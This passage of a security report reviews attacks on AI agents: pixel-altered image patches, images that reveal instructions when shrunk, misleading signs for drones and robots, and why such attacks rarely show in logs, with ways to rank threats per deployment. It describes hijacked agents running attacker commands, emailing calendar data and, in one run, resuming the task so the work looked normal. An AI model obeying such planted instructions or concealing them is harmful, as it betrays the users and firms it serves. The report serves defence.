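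In the other kind of attack, the attacker makes small changes to many pixels, calculated to push the model towards a particular output. The altered image contains no instruction that a person could read, even when enlarged, so this attack fits the OWASP definition less well.

### Malicious image patches

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) shows that pixel changes can make computer-using agents write out a harmful command. The altered patch covered about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or as a picture in a social media post. One command overloaded the computer's memory and another opened a pornographic website.

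The attacker needed the model's weights to calculate the changes, so the researchers used Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models. A patch made for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair. It never worked on other screenshots, even though those desktops differed mainly in where the icons were.

Patches made for 12 requests and 12 screenshots at once were much more robust. With new requests and new screenshots, they worked in 75 to 90% of attempts at the highest randomness setting tested, and every time with randomness off. The rates fell to between 24 and 98% with a different screen parser. They were 38 to 67% when the agent reached the post after several steps of ordinary work and the screen layout was new.

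Changing the model hindered the attack more. A patch made for three Llama models together worked at least 90% of the time on those three. It largely failed on the 90-billion-parameter model before that model was trained to follow instructions, even though the trained version was one of the three.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that if these agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems. This is true only if the image reaches all those agents.

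Some researchers have counted an attack as successful when the model wrote exactly the right command. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether such commands took effect. It tested five agents that run on open models, each of which visited a web page containing an image patch made for its model while doing a harmless task. Across 600 cases, the model produced the attacker's command in 84.5%, the runtime recognised it as an action in 47.0%, and the intended harm, such as copying a private key, occurred in 20.3%.

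The first figure appears to come from stored screenshots and the other two from live pages. The browser, which can crop, compress or slightly shift the image, therefore probably caused part of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0%. Some models also wrote the command in a form the runtime couldn't use, or kept inspecting the page instead of acting.

The 20.3% is also an average across five agents with very different success rates. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, accounted for 67 of the 122 successes, and the other four had an average rate of 11.5%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the command every time in the first test but never carried it out. The rate would probably be lower for an agent that only shops or reads news, since all the harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal.

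In one successful run, the agent carried out the attacker's command and then went back to its task, so the finished work could look normal.

### Models whose weights are secret

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their main models, so an attacker has to make the image using open models and hope that it also works on these closed ones. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) points out that most earlier attacks of this kind worked for one image at a time, which made them hard to reuse.

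Attacks that transfer between models have since become a more serious possibility. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no safer against this attack. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) showed altered images that led GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe the wrong thing. In one example, the models described elephants when shown a picture of a pizza.

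This is consistent with the failure on the fourth Llama model, because the attacks had different targets. Any answer about elephants was enough for a wrong description, whereas the Llama patches had to produce a command of 33 or 52 tokens without an error. A wrong description could still do harm, for example by leading an agent to buy the wrong product, but it falls far short of making an agent on a closed model run a command the attacker chose.

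### Images that change when a system shrinks them

An attacker can avoid the transfer problem by using written text, which most models can read, and hiding it only from the user. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes images that look harmless at full size but show instructions once the system has shrunk them. Shrinking combines several pixels into one, and common methods give some pixels more weight than others, so the small version can look quite different from the original.

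In the main demonstration, a user gave such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The agent then used a tool server from the automation company Zapier to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. Trail of Bits also got image-scaling attacks to work on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the agent service Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the small one. The researchers had to find out how each product shrank its images, but they didn't need any model's weights.

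Google acknowledged the finding but didn't consider it a vulnerability in the default configuration, since the user has to disable a safeguard. Trail of Bits had used the default configuration for Zapier's server, which approves all of that server's tool calls automatically. Both accounts can be right, because a user who accepted Zapier's defaults would have disabled Google's safeguard, perhaps without realising it.

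Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing the user the exact image the model will get. A preview helps someone who uploads a picture by hand, but not the wholesaler, whose agent opens suppliers' scans with nobody watching. The wholesaler would benefit more from another of the recommendations, requiring a person to confirm before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call.

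### Misleading signs for drones and vehicles

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a sign could redirect a model-controlled drone or car. The attacker knew the task and the system prompt, and could put up a sign and query the model, but couldn't see its weights. The researchers used GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model.

The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, without and with a sign. In the first three rows, the researchers digitally added signs to images they hadn't used to design the signs. The last two rows are from a small robot car that should have stopped for a car in front of it.

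| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated: choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Simulated: finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Street photographs: driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Physical: printed sign on the car ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Physical: printed sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

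In the driving test, InternVL gave the attacker's answer to a third of the images even when they had no sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

The physical tests measured the model's commands to the car, not collisions. The researchers photographed the scene from the robot's camera in different positions and lighting, then recorded the command the model gave. In one case, GPT-4o's response mentioned a possible collision but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move. The closest to a complete test was a simulated flight, in which the drone landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with a sign and in none without one.

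Attacks designed for a single view worked less well when the view changed. On GPT-4o, landing signs designed for individual images worked on 84% of those images but only 48% of new ones. A sign designed for several images worked on 71% of new ones.

### Printed notes on newer models

In August 2026, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues reported lower rates in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed a real table holding fruit, vegetables, three baskets and one of 20 printed notes, then asked a model to plan a robot arm's next move, which the arm did not carry out. The 1,800 trials per model consisted of 180 combinations of note, layout and command, each repeated ten times with randomness turned down, so the sample is effectively smaller than 1,800.

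| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it, if mentioned | Obeyed overall | After a warning | After a second check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

Multiplying the first two percentages gives the third. Gemini noticed the notes far more often than GPT-4o but also overruled more of those it noticed, so the two models had similar overall rates.

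The averages combine notes with very different success rates. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while those written to look like a system, operator or safety instruction worked about 70% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini. More detailed commands from the operator didn't help the models resist the notes. Notes that proposed a different sorting rule never worked when the operator's command stated no rule, but Gemini followed them in 38% of trials when it did. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite.

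All three models were old by late 2026. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which studied wearable devices, tested 12 models, including the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models were generally more susceptible, and Qwen3-VL-235B was among the worst. A smaller model from the same family was the safest in the robot test, so a model family's reputation is not a reliable guide for operators. Larger models may be more vulnerable because they read signs better. Burbano and colleagues give the same explanation for why their signs carried over to new images better on GPT-4o than on InternVL.

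### Signs that an agent should obey

Samarakoon and colleagues stopped every attack by covering all text in the image before passing it to the model. This works for sorting fruit, but it would work poorly for a robot that has to read medicine labels and would be dangerous in a car.

A sign that orders a right turn may direct a car around a roadblock or off a cliff, and the image doesn't show who put it there. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem trust boundary confusion. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with both helpful and misleading signs. The models often made little use of either kind, but those with better spatial perception followed harmful signs more readily than helpful ones. Six existing defences made agents ignore too many useful signs.

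Chang and colleagues propose separating the part of the system that reads a sign from the part that decides whether to trust it. In their tests, this preserved more than 95% of the helpful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. A good forgery in a plausible place would presumably still be hard to catch, as it would be for a human driver.

### Open models and standard screens

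Outside the laboratory, an attacker who relies on pixel changes often doesn't know which model an agent uses or how the image will appear on its screen. In one test by Liu and colleagues, a patch worked in 11 of 12 cases at its intended position and in none of 96 when they moved it to eight nearby positions. Readable text doesn't need such precision, and an attacker may have easier options than pixel changes or text.

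These obstacles are smaller for some deployments. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and a firm that installs a popular agent with its default settings may have the same screen size and parser as thousands of others. An attacker who publishes a web page also chooses where the image goes on it, and the patches made for 12 screenshots show that an attacker can allow for some variation in layout. A firm that runs an open computer-using agent in its standard configuration is therefore more exposed to pixel attacks than one whose agent uses a closed model. The closed model may be just as likely to follow a readable note, though.

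Blurring or recompressing screenshots could disrupt the pixel changes, but could also make the agent worse at reading the screen. Aichberger and colleagues suggest a separate checker that compares the planned action with the user's request and never sees the image, though they haven't tested it. For now they advise people to avoid these agents or run them in a virtual machine that holds no sensitive data. The wholesaler's agent needs access to the bank, so the firm would have to limit payments to approved accounts instead.

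## Why these attacks seldom appear in production logs

OWASP's 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in August, has the best public count of what goes wrong with LLM applications. Earlier editions ranked risks only by practitioners' votes. For this edition, according to the software security company ReversingLabs, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Classifiers sorted 6,639 of them, and the other 1,075, about one in seven, had too little detail to sort.

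The vote still carried three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter, because the project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

Practitioners voted prompt injection the biggest risk and it kept first place, although it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti reports that misinformation, which covers wrong answers that lead to bad decisions or actions, came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident count, the widest gap on the list. Misinformation finished seventh.

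An example with invented scores shows how much the weights matter. If prompt injection got 100 points in the vote and 10 for incidents, its total would be 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5. Misinformation, with 20 points in the vote and 90 for incidents, would get 37.5.

The ranking doesn't measure how often each of the less common attacks happens, because it groups them into broader categories. False memories and misleading images both come under prompt injection, and malicious tools share the supply chain category with tampered models. Some injections could also be misfiled. If an injection makes an agent leak customer data and the record describes only the leak, a classifier will probably file it under information disclosure.

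A low count could mean that few attackers try, defences stop those who do, the logs don't show the attack, or nobody reports it. These explanations can all be true at once, but they have different implications for a firm whose own logs are clean.

### Attackers have cheaper options

Most attackers want a result, such as money or access, and have no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works. They can resell the access a stolen API key provides, but inflating an agent's tool results gives them nothing to sell. They can also persuade a person to install a fake prerequisite without the suitable model's weights and the large amount of computation they would need to attack an agent by altering an image's pixels.

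Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made this argument before agents were common, in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. The paper compared academic attacks on machine learning with attacks in practice, and found that real attackers mostly used simple tricks. Many academic attacks depend on calculating a gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, about Microsoft's authorised attacks on AI systems. Simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, so the testers seldom needed anything harder.

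If this explanation is right, the attacks found in real use should be simple and take little effort, and those that take much more effort should appear only in research. The known cases fit this well. Companies planted memories with ordinary web links, criminals copied the names of popular skills, and the malicious models found in November 2026 had altered templates or hidden programs instead of trained backdoors. Pixel attacks, backdoors in weights and large increases in token use come almost entirely from researchers.

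The lack of logged cases is weak evidence that backdoors and eavesdropping are rare, since a competent attacker would leave little to find. Self-spreading text is easier to check for because posts on Moltbook, the social network for agents, are public. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts there but no evidence of much success. So some people do try attacks with no obvious profit, perhaps out of curiosity.

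Attacks can also become easier. Planting a memory in an agent took some skill until somebody released a free code package for it, and Microsoft then found 31 companies trying to plant memories. A firm that relies on an attack being too difficult to attempt has to keep checking whether it has become easier.

### Defences stop attempts before they become incidents

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". A blocked attempt produces no victim and usually no vulnerability record, so a risk that everyone works hard to prevent could have few recorded incidents.

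Limiting what an agent can access can contain an attack even if the model is fooled. Dave Hayes of the login software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record and not the whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". The attack would then appear in the logs of the company running the agent, but not in any public database of attacks.

This could reconcile OWASP's explanation with a remark by Steve Wilson, the project's founder, that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, limits on what agents can do probably contribute more to defence than the models' own resistance.

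Invicti takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working. The count can't establish that, because it would also be low if few people tried these attacks. Records of blocked attempts would help distinguish the two explanations, but a collection of vulnerabilities and harms would mostly omit them. Comparing protected and unprotected targets would also help.

Some marketplace evidence supports the defence effect. VirusTotal found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub before the marketplace introduced scanning, and Unit 42 later found only five that got past it. The Paperclip attacker's packages stayed up for hours on PyPI, while the same attacker's skills stayed up for weeks on a less closely watched registry. Pillar Security's unprotected decoy servers recorded hundreds of attack sessions a day.

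Defences can hardly explain why production logs seldom show attempts to infect agents or inflate their bills, because few deployments have any against these attacks. None of the public OpenClaw configurations examined in *AgentWorm* had the sandbox switched on, and almost none of the tool-server projects in *Persistent Billable State* limited cost. Either few people try these attacks or the victims don't notice them.

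### What an agent's log leaves out

A typical agent log contains the user's request, the model's output, each tool call with its arguments and result, and the number of tokens used. It can show when the wholesaler's agent paid an invoice and who approved the payment, but it may not show why the agent chose that bank account.

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's email on 3 March and saves a note with the wrong account number. On 14 April it retrieves the note and proposes a payment, which an employee approves. The April log records a permitted tool, valid credentials and an approval, as it would for any other payment. The cause is in the March log, which the firm will have deleted if it keeps logs for only 30 days.

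*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how harm can result from a combination of actions that were each authorised, and how an attacker can plant the cause of harm weeks before it has any effect. A monitoring system would miss the first kind of attack if it judged each action separately, and the second if it judged each session separately.

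Several other attacks are hard to see in an agent's log. The log doesn't record the extra recipient that postmark-mcp added to emails, a thief's use of a stolen API key, or an eavesdropper's recordings. When a runtime shrinks an image, the log may keep the harmless original rather than the smaller version in which the model read an instruction. If a trigger activates a backdoor, the log shows the harmful action but not that training caused it.

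If logs often miss attacks, we would expect people to discover them in other ways. The table lists how people discovered several of the real cases in the preceding sections.

| Case | Who reported it | Where they found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links that plant memories | Microsoft | Email traffic |
| postmark-mcp | Koi | A public software package |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub | VirusTotal, Snyk and others | Files in the marketplace |
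| Copies of Paperclip's skills | Zenity Labs | A public registry |
| Trade in access to models | Pillar Security | Its own decoy servers |
| Large bills from stolen credentials | Mandiant | Investigations at client firms |
| Models with altered templates | Düzgün | Files on Hugging Face |

None of these reports came from a firm that noticed an attack in its own agent's log. Mandiant's investigators presumably examined their clients' records, but stolen credentials leave traces mainly in the provider's account records.

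The table is still weaker evidence than it looks, because a lack of reporting would explain the pattern as well as poor logs would. Security companies publish what they find in places they can search, and they have a commercial reason to do so. A wholesaler that found a false memory in its own log would probably fix the problem and tell nobody.

### Better monitoring and its limits

Conventional software often fails with an error message or another recognisable symptom. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks on LLM applications often cause failures that can only be understood in context. Their position paper divides an application's work into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the final response, and proposes what to record at each one.

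For a retrieved document, they would record its source, its age, its rank in the search results and a hash (a short code that changes if the text is altered). For a tool result, they would record whether its format and length are as expected, whether it contains text that reads like an instruction, and where in the prompt the runtime put it. They would also record when the output of one step becomes the input of another. With these records, the wholesaler could trace the April payment back through the note to the March email.

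It is easier to trace a payment after someone complains than to notice it in the logs without a complaint. Zhang and colleagues treat commanding language in a tool result as a strong warning sign, since a tool should normally return data. That would help catch crude injections, but an email that politely gives a new account number contains no command, and many honest tool descriptions contain commands.

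The proposal also covers only events after deployment, so it excludes attacks on training. It is a position paper that argues for these records but does not measure how many attacks they would reveal.

More detailed logs can also expose confidential data. Respan (2026), a company that sells monitoring and testing for LLM applications, notes that the OWASP list includes logs, tool-call arguments and records of a model's reasoning among the places where such data can leak. The wholesaler would have to store its suppliers' emails and bank details for months to trace a false account number, and somebody could steal them.

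### Incidents that nobody reports or labels

Even when a victim notices the harm, the attack may never be correctly named in a public record. The wholesaler would probably tell its bank that the misdirected payment was invoice fraud, and might not mention the agent's memory. An attack that inflates a bill looks like an agent stuck in a loop. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that both exhaust the budget.

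Vulnerability databases list flaws in products, so an attack is less likely to get a record if the vendor or maintainers don't accept that it involves a flaw. That was the case for several attacks in the preceding sections, including session smuggling, the leaked ServiceNow ticket, image scaling and inflated tool results. The vendors and maintainers may be right about who should fix what. BodySnatcher, the other ServiceNow case, was an ordinary flaw with a patch.

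New reporting laws may not fill this gap. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents involving their products. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) describes this duty as "aimed elsewhere". The wholesaler is a user, not a manufacturer, and a false note in its agent's memory isn't necessarily a vulnerability in anyone's product.

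If underreporting is common, public knowledge should increase sharply whenever someone with private data publishes. This has happened at least twice. Microsoft's report on planted memories made MITRE's rating of the technique outdated within a day. In November, Google Cloud used several of Mandiant's cases to describe thefts of model access, without naming the victims. There is no way to tell how many other firms have similar cases in their files.

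### Databases that count too much

Public records can also exaggerate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that has an entry on the links that plant memories, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*. The entry's AI-generated summary gives the number of companies as "over 50". Microsoft reported 50 prompts from 31 companies, so that figure is probably the number of prompts.

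The same page classifies the case as an incident, meaning that harm occurred, because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts. However, Microsoft didn't report that any assistant had stored one of these memories. The OECD warns that the monitor's information doesn't represent its official views, but anyone who counted incidents from this entry would record a confirmed harm and overstate the number of companies by at least 60%.

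Some collections define an incident broadly. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset by a developer who uses the name emmanuelgjr, includes real attacks, disclosed vulnerabilities, research demonstrations and security testers' findings. It also has one entry for each kind of test in garak, NVIDIA's program for finding weaknesses in language models, so the number of incidents could rise when a researcher adds a new test to garak, even if no attack has occurred.

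The dataset labels these categories and marks each entry as curated, reviewed or automatic, so a careful user can filter the entries, but not a headline total. The June 2026 announcement of *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* gives the total as 7,725 "real-world & research incidents", close to OWASP's 7,714. That may be a coincidence, but OWASP's collection also draws on vulnerability databases, and researchers find many vulnerabilities before any attacker uses them, so 7,714 is not a count of victims.

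Research papers have similar problems. Chu introduces three "production incidents" but describes them as things that can happen, and gives no dates or victims.

### How much a quiet log can rule out

A clean log is some evidence of safety, and under simple assumptions a firm can calculate how much. Suppose the wholesaler's agent ran 6,000 sessions last year and nobody found an attack in its log. If each session had the same chance p of containing an attack, independently of the others, the chance of none in n sessions would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

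(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 6,000 sessions, the upper bound is 3/6,000, or 0.05%. The true rate may be zero, but three attacks a year would also be compatible with the clean log.

This assumes that the firm would have recognised every attack. If it recognises only a share d of them, the upper bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(n·d).

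| Share of attacks recognised | Upper bound per session | Attacks a year at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.05% | 3 |
| 20% | 0.25% | 15 |
| 1% | 5% | 300 |
| 0% | None | Up to 6,000 |

The eavesdropping in the last row never appears in an agent's log. Somebody can record the agent's encrypted traffic without leaving an entry, so even ten years of logs with no sign of eavesdropping are not evidence that it hasn't happened.

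Firms rarely know d, the share of attacks that log reviewers notice, but they can estimate it by planting harmless attacks. If a tester plants 20 false notes and reviewers notice four, the estimate is 20%. With so few tests, the true share could be from about 6% to 44%. At 6%, the upper bound on the attack rate rises to 0.83% of sessions, or 50 attacks a year. The estimate also applies only to attacks like those the tester planted.

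### When the attacker chooses the session

Assuming that sessions are independent is reasonable when attackers attack indiscriminately, such as by scanning the internet for open servers, but not when someone has chosen a particular target.

If the wholesaler's 6,000 sessions involve 150 suppliers, a supplier's fortieth honest invoice provides little evidence about whether another supplier is dishonest. The relevant n is therefore closer to 150 than to 6,000. Even if the firm would recognise every attack, the upper bound on the share of suppliers who would attack in a year is 3/150, or 2%.

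Attackers also choose when to attack. The copies of Paperclip's skills were harmless for their first six days, so users had no warning of what would happen on the seventh. Someone targeting the wholesaler might behave honestly for a year and change the account number just before the largest payment. They could first test the attack on their own copy of the agent and discard any version that showed up in its logs. For such an attacker, d is lower than in the firm's own tests.

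A single attack can also affect many sessions. One false note may influence every later payment to that supplier, so ten bad payments could have one cause. Counting them as ten attacks would overstate how often people attack the firm and might lead it to look for nine other notes that don't exist.

### What benchmarks leave out

Laboratory tests could fill some of these gaps because they don't depend on anyone noticing an attack in a log. But Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and reports that none of the benchmarks among them evaluated either of two classes of threat. The first consists of attacks that build up across sessions, such as planting false memories. The second includes backdoors in a model's weights and harmful behaviour with no single identifiable cause.

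An agent could therefore score better every year on the surveyed benchmarks while becoming easier to attack through its memory. There was also little research overall on slow attacks against parts of a system outside the single agent, such as its links to other agents and the marketplaces it uses. These attacks accounted for nine of the 144 places to which Chu assigned the papers (6.3%), although he considers these threats the most severe.

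Chu sorted the papers alone, and his search largely excluded company reports and conference talks, where much of the work on real attacks appears. His claim that two classes of threat have no benchmark also seems too strong, because his rules place backdoors in one of those classes and he describes BackdoorLLM, published in 2025, as the first comprehensive benchmark of backdoors. He may have meant that no benchmark tests such threats in complete agents.

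Since his search ended, *Hidden in Memory* and the study by Dash and colleagues have tested attacks that last from one session to the next. Both measured how well the attacks work but not how often anyone tries them.

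## How to tell which threats concern a given deployment

A firm can rule out some attacks without knowing how often they happen, because each attack depends on a feature that the firm's agent may lack. Nobody can plant a false memory in an agent that carries nothing from one session to the next. Such a feature is a precondition, and the firm should check for it before asking anything else. Four questions, in this order, sort most threats:

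1. Does the deployment have the feature the attack needs?
2. Can a plausible attacker reach that feature?
3. Would that attacker gain more this way than by an easier route?
4. How bad would the result be, and could anyone undo it?

### Removing a threat and ranking it

If the deployment lacks the feature an attack depends on, the firm can cross that attack off its list. The answers about reach, gain and harm only change an attack's rank on the list.

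Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance each year that a supplier plants a false bank account in the memory of the wholesaler's agent, and that this would cost the firm $60,000. The expected loss is $300 a year. If there is also a 1 in 10 chance each year that somebody inflates the agent's bill by $500, the expected loss from that attack is $50 a year, so the rarer attack deserves more attention. These figures are invented, and the order would reverse if the chance of a false memory were 1 in 2,000. But if the agent has no persistent memory, that chance is zero, even if the firm has misjudged suppliers' motives or the size of the payment.

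A firm can check how its agent is configured, but it can only guess how likely strangers are to attack the agent. That likelihood can also rise without the firm doing anything, as it probably did when someone released free code for planting memories in agents.

Whether a deployment meets a precondition depends on what its features do, not on what the vendor calls them. An agent with its memory setting switched off still has persistent memory if it reads old tickets, a shared document or its own configuration file at the start of each session. Ruling out one attack also doesn't rule out the harm it could cause. Even without memory, the wholesaler's agent could still read a malicious invoice and pay the wrong account in the same session.

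Whether an attack can reach a deployment depends on who can give the agent something to read or observe its activity. For example, any supplier can email the wholesaler, but only the wholesaler's internet provider and a few others can record its network traffic.

Even an attacker with access may prefer another method. A dishonest supplier could write to the bookkeeper about a new bank account instead of attacking the agent. Attacking the agent makes sense if the bookkeeper would notice a fraud that the agent would miss, so this threat grows as the firm lets the agent pay without approval.

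Some harms are easier to undo than others. A firm can revoke a stolen key in minutes and may recover a misdirected payment if it notices quickly, but a hospital can't undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis.

### The seven cases compared

In the table, "observed attack" means somebody tried the attack outside a laboratory, whether or not it worked. A patched flaw is one that vendors accepted and fixed.

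| Case | Precondition | Likely attacker | Strongest evidence | Who can set it aside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False memories | Text that outsiders can influence and later sessions read | Companies promoting themselves, fraudsters | Observed attack: links from 31 companies | Agents that carry nothing between sessions |
| Malicious extensions | Skills, tool servers or packages from third parties | Criminals after credentials | Observed attack: skills on ClawHub, postmark-mcp | Agents with only in-house tools and no way to install others |
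| Inflated bills | A key or server a thief can use, or requests and tool results that outsiders can lengthen | Resellers of model access, people who want to hurt the firm | Observed attack for stolen keys, laboratory result for inflated tool results | Users on a flat fee who have no key or server of their own |
| Eavesdropping on encrypted traffic | Traffic that crosses a network someone else can watch | Network operators, states | Patched flaw: several providers changed how they send answers | Agents whose traffic stays on the operator's own network |
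| Infection between agents | Text or requests that pass from one agent to another | Experimenters, users with few permissions | Laboratory result, plus public attempts with no known outbreak | Single agents that share no inbox, document or repository with others |
| Poisoned training data | A model trained on data from outside, so every model | People who publish models or supply training examples | Laboratory result for backdoors in weights, observed attack for malware in model files | Nobody entirely, though users of an unmodified hosted model must leave it to the provider |
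| Misleading images | Images from outsiders that reach the model | Suppliers, advertisers, anyone who can put up a sign | Laboratory result, including tests on commercial products | Agents that take only text |

Setting a threat aside is different from ranking it low. Because its traffic crosses the internet, the wholesaler can't set eavesdropping aside, but it can rank that threat near the bottom, since hardly anyone would profit from knowing when the wholesaler pays its invoices.

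### Eight agent designs on one model

*Agent-Fence*, by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, tests how much an agent's design affects its security when the model stays the same. They ran eight designs on Qwen2.5-32B and tried 14 classes of attack while the agents worked on 91 research questions. They counted a security break when, for example, an agent used a tool without permission, obeyed someone with no authority over it, or adopted a goal the attacker had planted. The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT.

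The researchers also switched off individual features in two of the agents. Turning off persistent memory reduced successful attacks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35%, and turning off automatic retries made the agents much less exposed to denial of wallet.

Looser settings, such as wider tool access or a larger retry budget, raised the break rate for denial of wallet from 58% to 81% and for abuse of code execution from 22% to 49%. The same settings changed the rates for poisoned documents and manipulated plans by less than ten percentage points. An operator can therefore reduce some threats by tightening limits, but others depend more on what the agent remembers and how it plans.

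The exact rates are not very reliable. The paper gives the average rate for denial of wallet under standard settings as both 62% and 58%. It also says direct prompt injection succeeds against all eight designs in at least 30% of runs, but gives an average below 20% for that attack, which is impossible if both figures describe the same runs. The effects of removing memory and retries are easier to believe because they fit how the attacks work, but they come from only two agents and one fairly old model.

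Puppala and colleagues have a label for attacks that can't affect an agent because it lacks the necessary interface. They gave it to only 5 of the 112 combinations of design and attack. (A caption in the paper gives the label a weaker meaning, that the design largely mitigates the attack.) The number is small because all eight designs are meant for general use and have most of the features an attacker could want. A narrower deployment should be able to rule out far more attacks.

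### A customer-service bot without memory

Suppose an online shop has a bot that answers questions in text, looks up orders and passes refund requests to a second agent, which can refund up to $50 without approval. The bot runs on a hosted model and keeps no memory between chats.

The shop can cross off false memories, provided neither agent reads old tickets. It can cross off misleading images until it lets customers upload photographs of damaged goods. It can also cross off malicious extensions, since it wrote the tools itself and the bot can't install others.

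The link to the refund agent comes first because any customer can reach it and the reward is money. AppOmni's demonstration on ServiceNow showed that a user with few permissions can get one agent to misuse another agent's permissions. A trick that works on an agent can be repeated hundreds of times in a night, although most cheats may not bother with the agents because it is easier to claim that a parcel never arrived. The shop can contain the damage by limiting daily refunds and using ordinary code to check that the order exists.

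The second concern is the bill. Thieves steal API keys and run up charges, and a customer can send requests that make the agent do far more work than they are worth. A spending limit at the provider keeps the loss small.

A backdoor in the model comes third, mainly because the shop's only defense is to limit what the agents can do. Eavesdropping comes last, because someone watching a customer's connection might learn only that the customer asked about a parcel. For a clinic's bot, which people ask about symptoms, eavesdropping could easily come first.

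### A coding agent on a developer's laptop

A developer's coding agent runs commands, installs packages, loads skills and reads repositories that other people edit. It has the developer's access, so it can reach the passwords and cloud keys on the laptop. This deployment meets all seven preconditions to some degree.

For an agent on a developer's laptop, malicious skills and packages are the most pressing threat. Criminals already publish them, stolen credentials are easy to sell, and the agent may install a package that the developer never looks at. The developer can revoke stolen credentials but can't undo a leak of source code. Running the agent in an isolated environment, with only the credentials the task needs, would help more than any scanner.

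Stolen model keys are second, largely because a malicious skill is a good way to steal them.

The next threat is text that spreads through a shared repository or persists in the agent's configuration file, which includes both infection and false memories. The evidence on spread comes from laboratories, but one change to a shared file can reach every colleague's agent. Version control makes such a change easier to undo than a false memory in a consumer assistant, because the team can see who changed the file and restore the old version.

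A backdoored model ranks fourth if the developer uses a well-known hosted model. It would rank second if the developer downloaded an unfamiliar coding model, because the altered chat templates found in November 2026 contained instructions for agents to download and run a script.

Misleading images and eavesdropping rank lowest for this deployment. The agent may occasionally look at a screenshot, but anyone who can add an image to the project can usually add text too, which is an easier way to attack. An eavesdropper would mostly learn that a developer is writing code.

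### A personal assistant with memory and installed skills

This assistant reads its owner's email, manages their calendar, browses the web and remembers their preferences. The owner has installed a dozen skills from a public marketplace and pays for the tokens it uses.

Malicious skills are again the first concern, because they have all of the assistant's access. They can also write to its memory, so checking skills helps protect the memory too.

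False memories are a close second. Anyone who can send the owner an email or a link can try to plant one, and the owner may not notice for months. They rank below third-party skills because the attempts Microsoft found were mostly advertising, and a biased recommendation usually does less harm than a stolen password. False memories would rank first if the owner removed all third-party skills or let the assistant make payments.

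Stolen keys and inflated bills rank third, and a spending limit can cap the loss. Infection between agents ranks fourth, or third if the assistant regularly exchanges messages with other people's agents. Misleading images rank fifth, since hostile text is again an easier way to attack.

Eavesdropping and backdoors are last for most owners. A journalist or a dissident should put eavesdropping near the top.

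### A hospital agent on self-hosted weights

A hospital runs an agent using downloaded model weights on its own servers, which have no internet connection. The agent reads patient records and scanned referral letters, writes summaries, and suggests orders for a doctor to approve. Its summaries go into the patient's record, which the agent reads again at the next visit.

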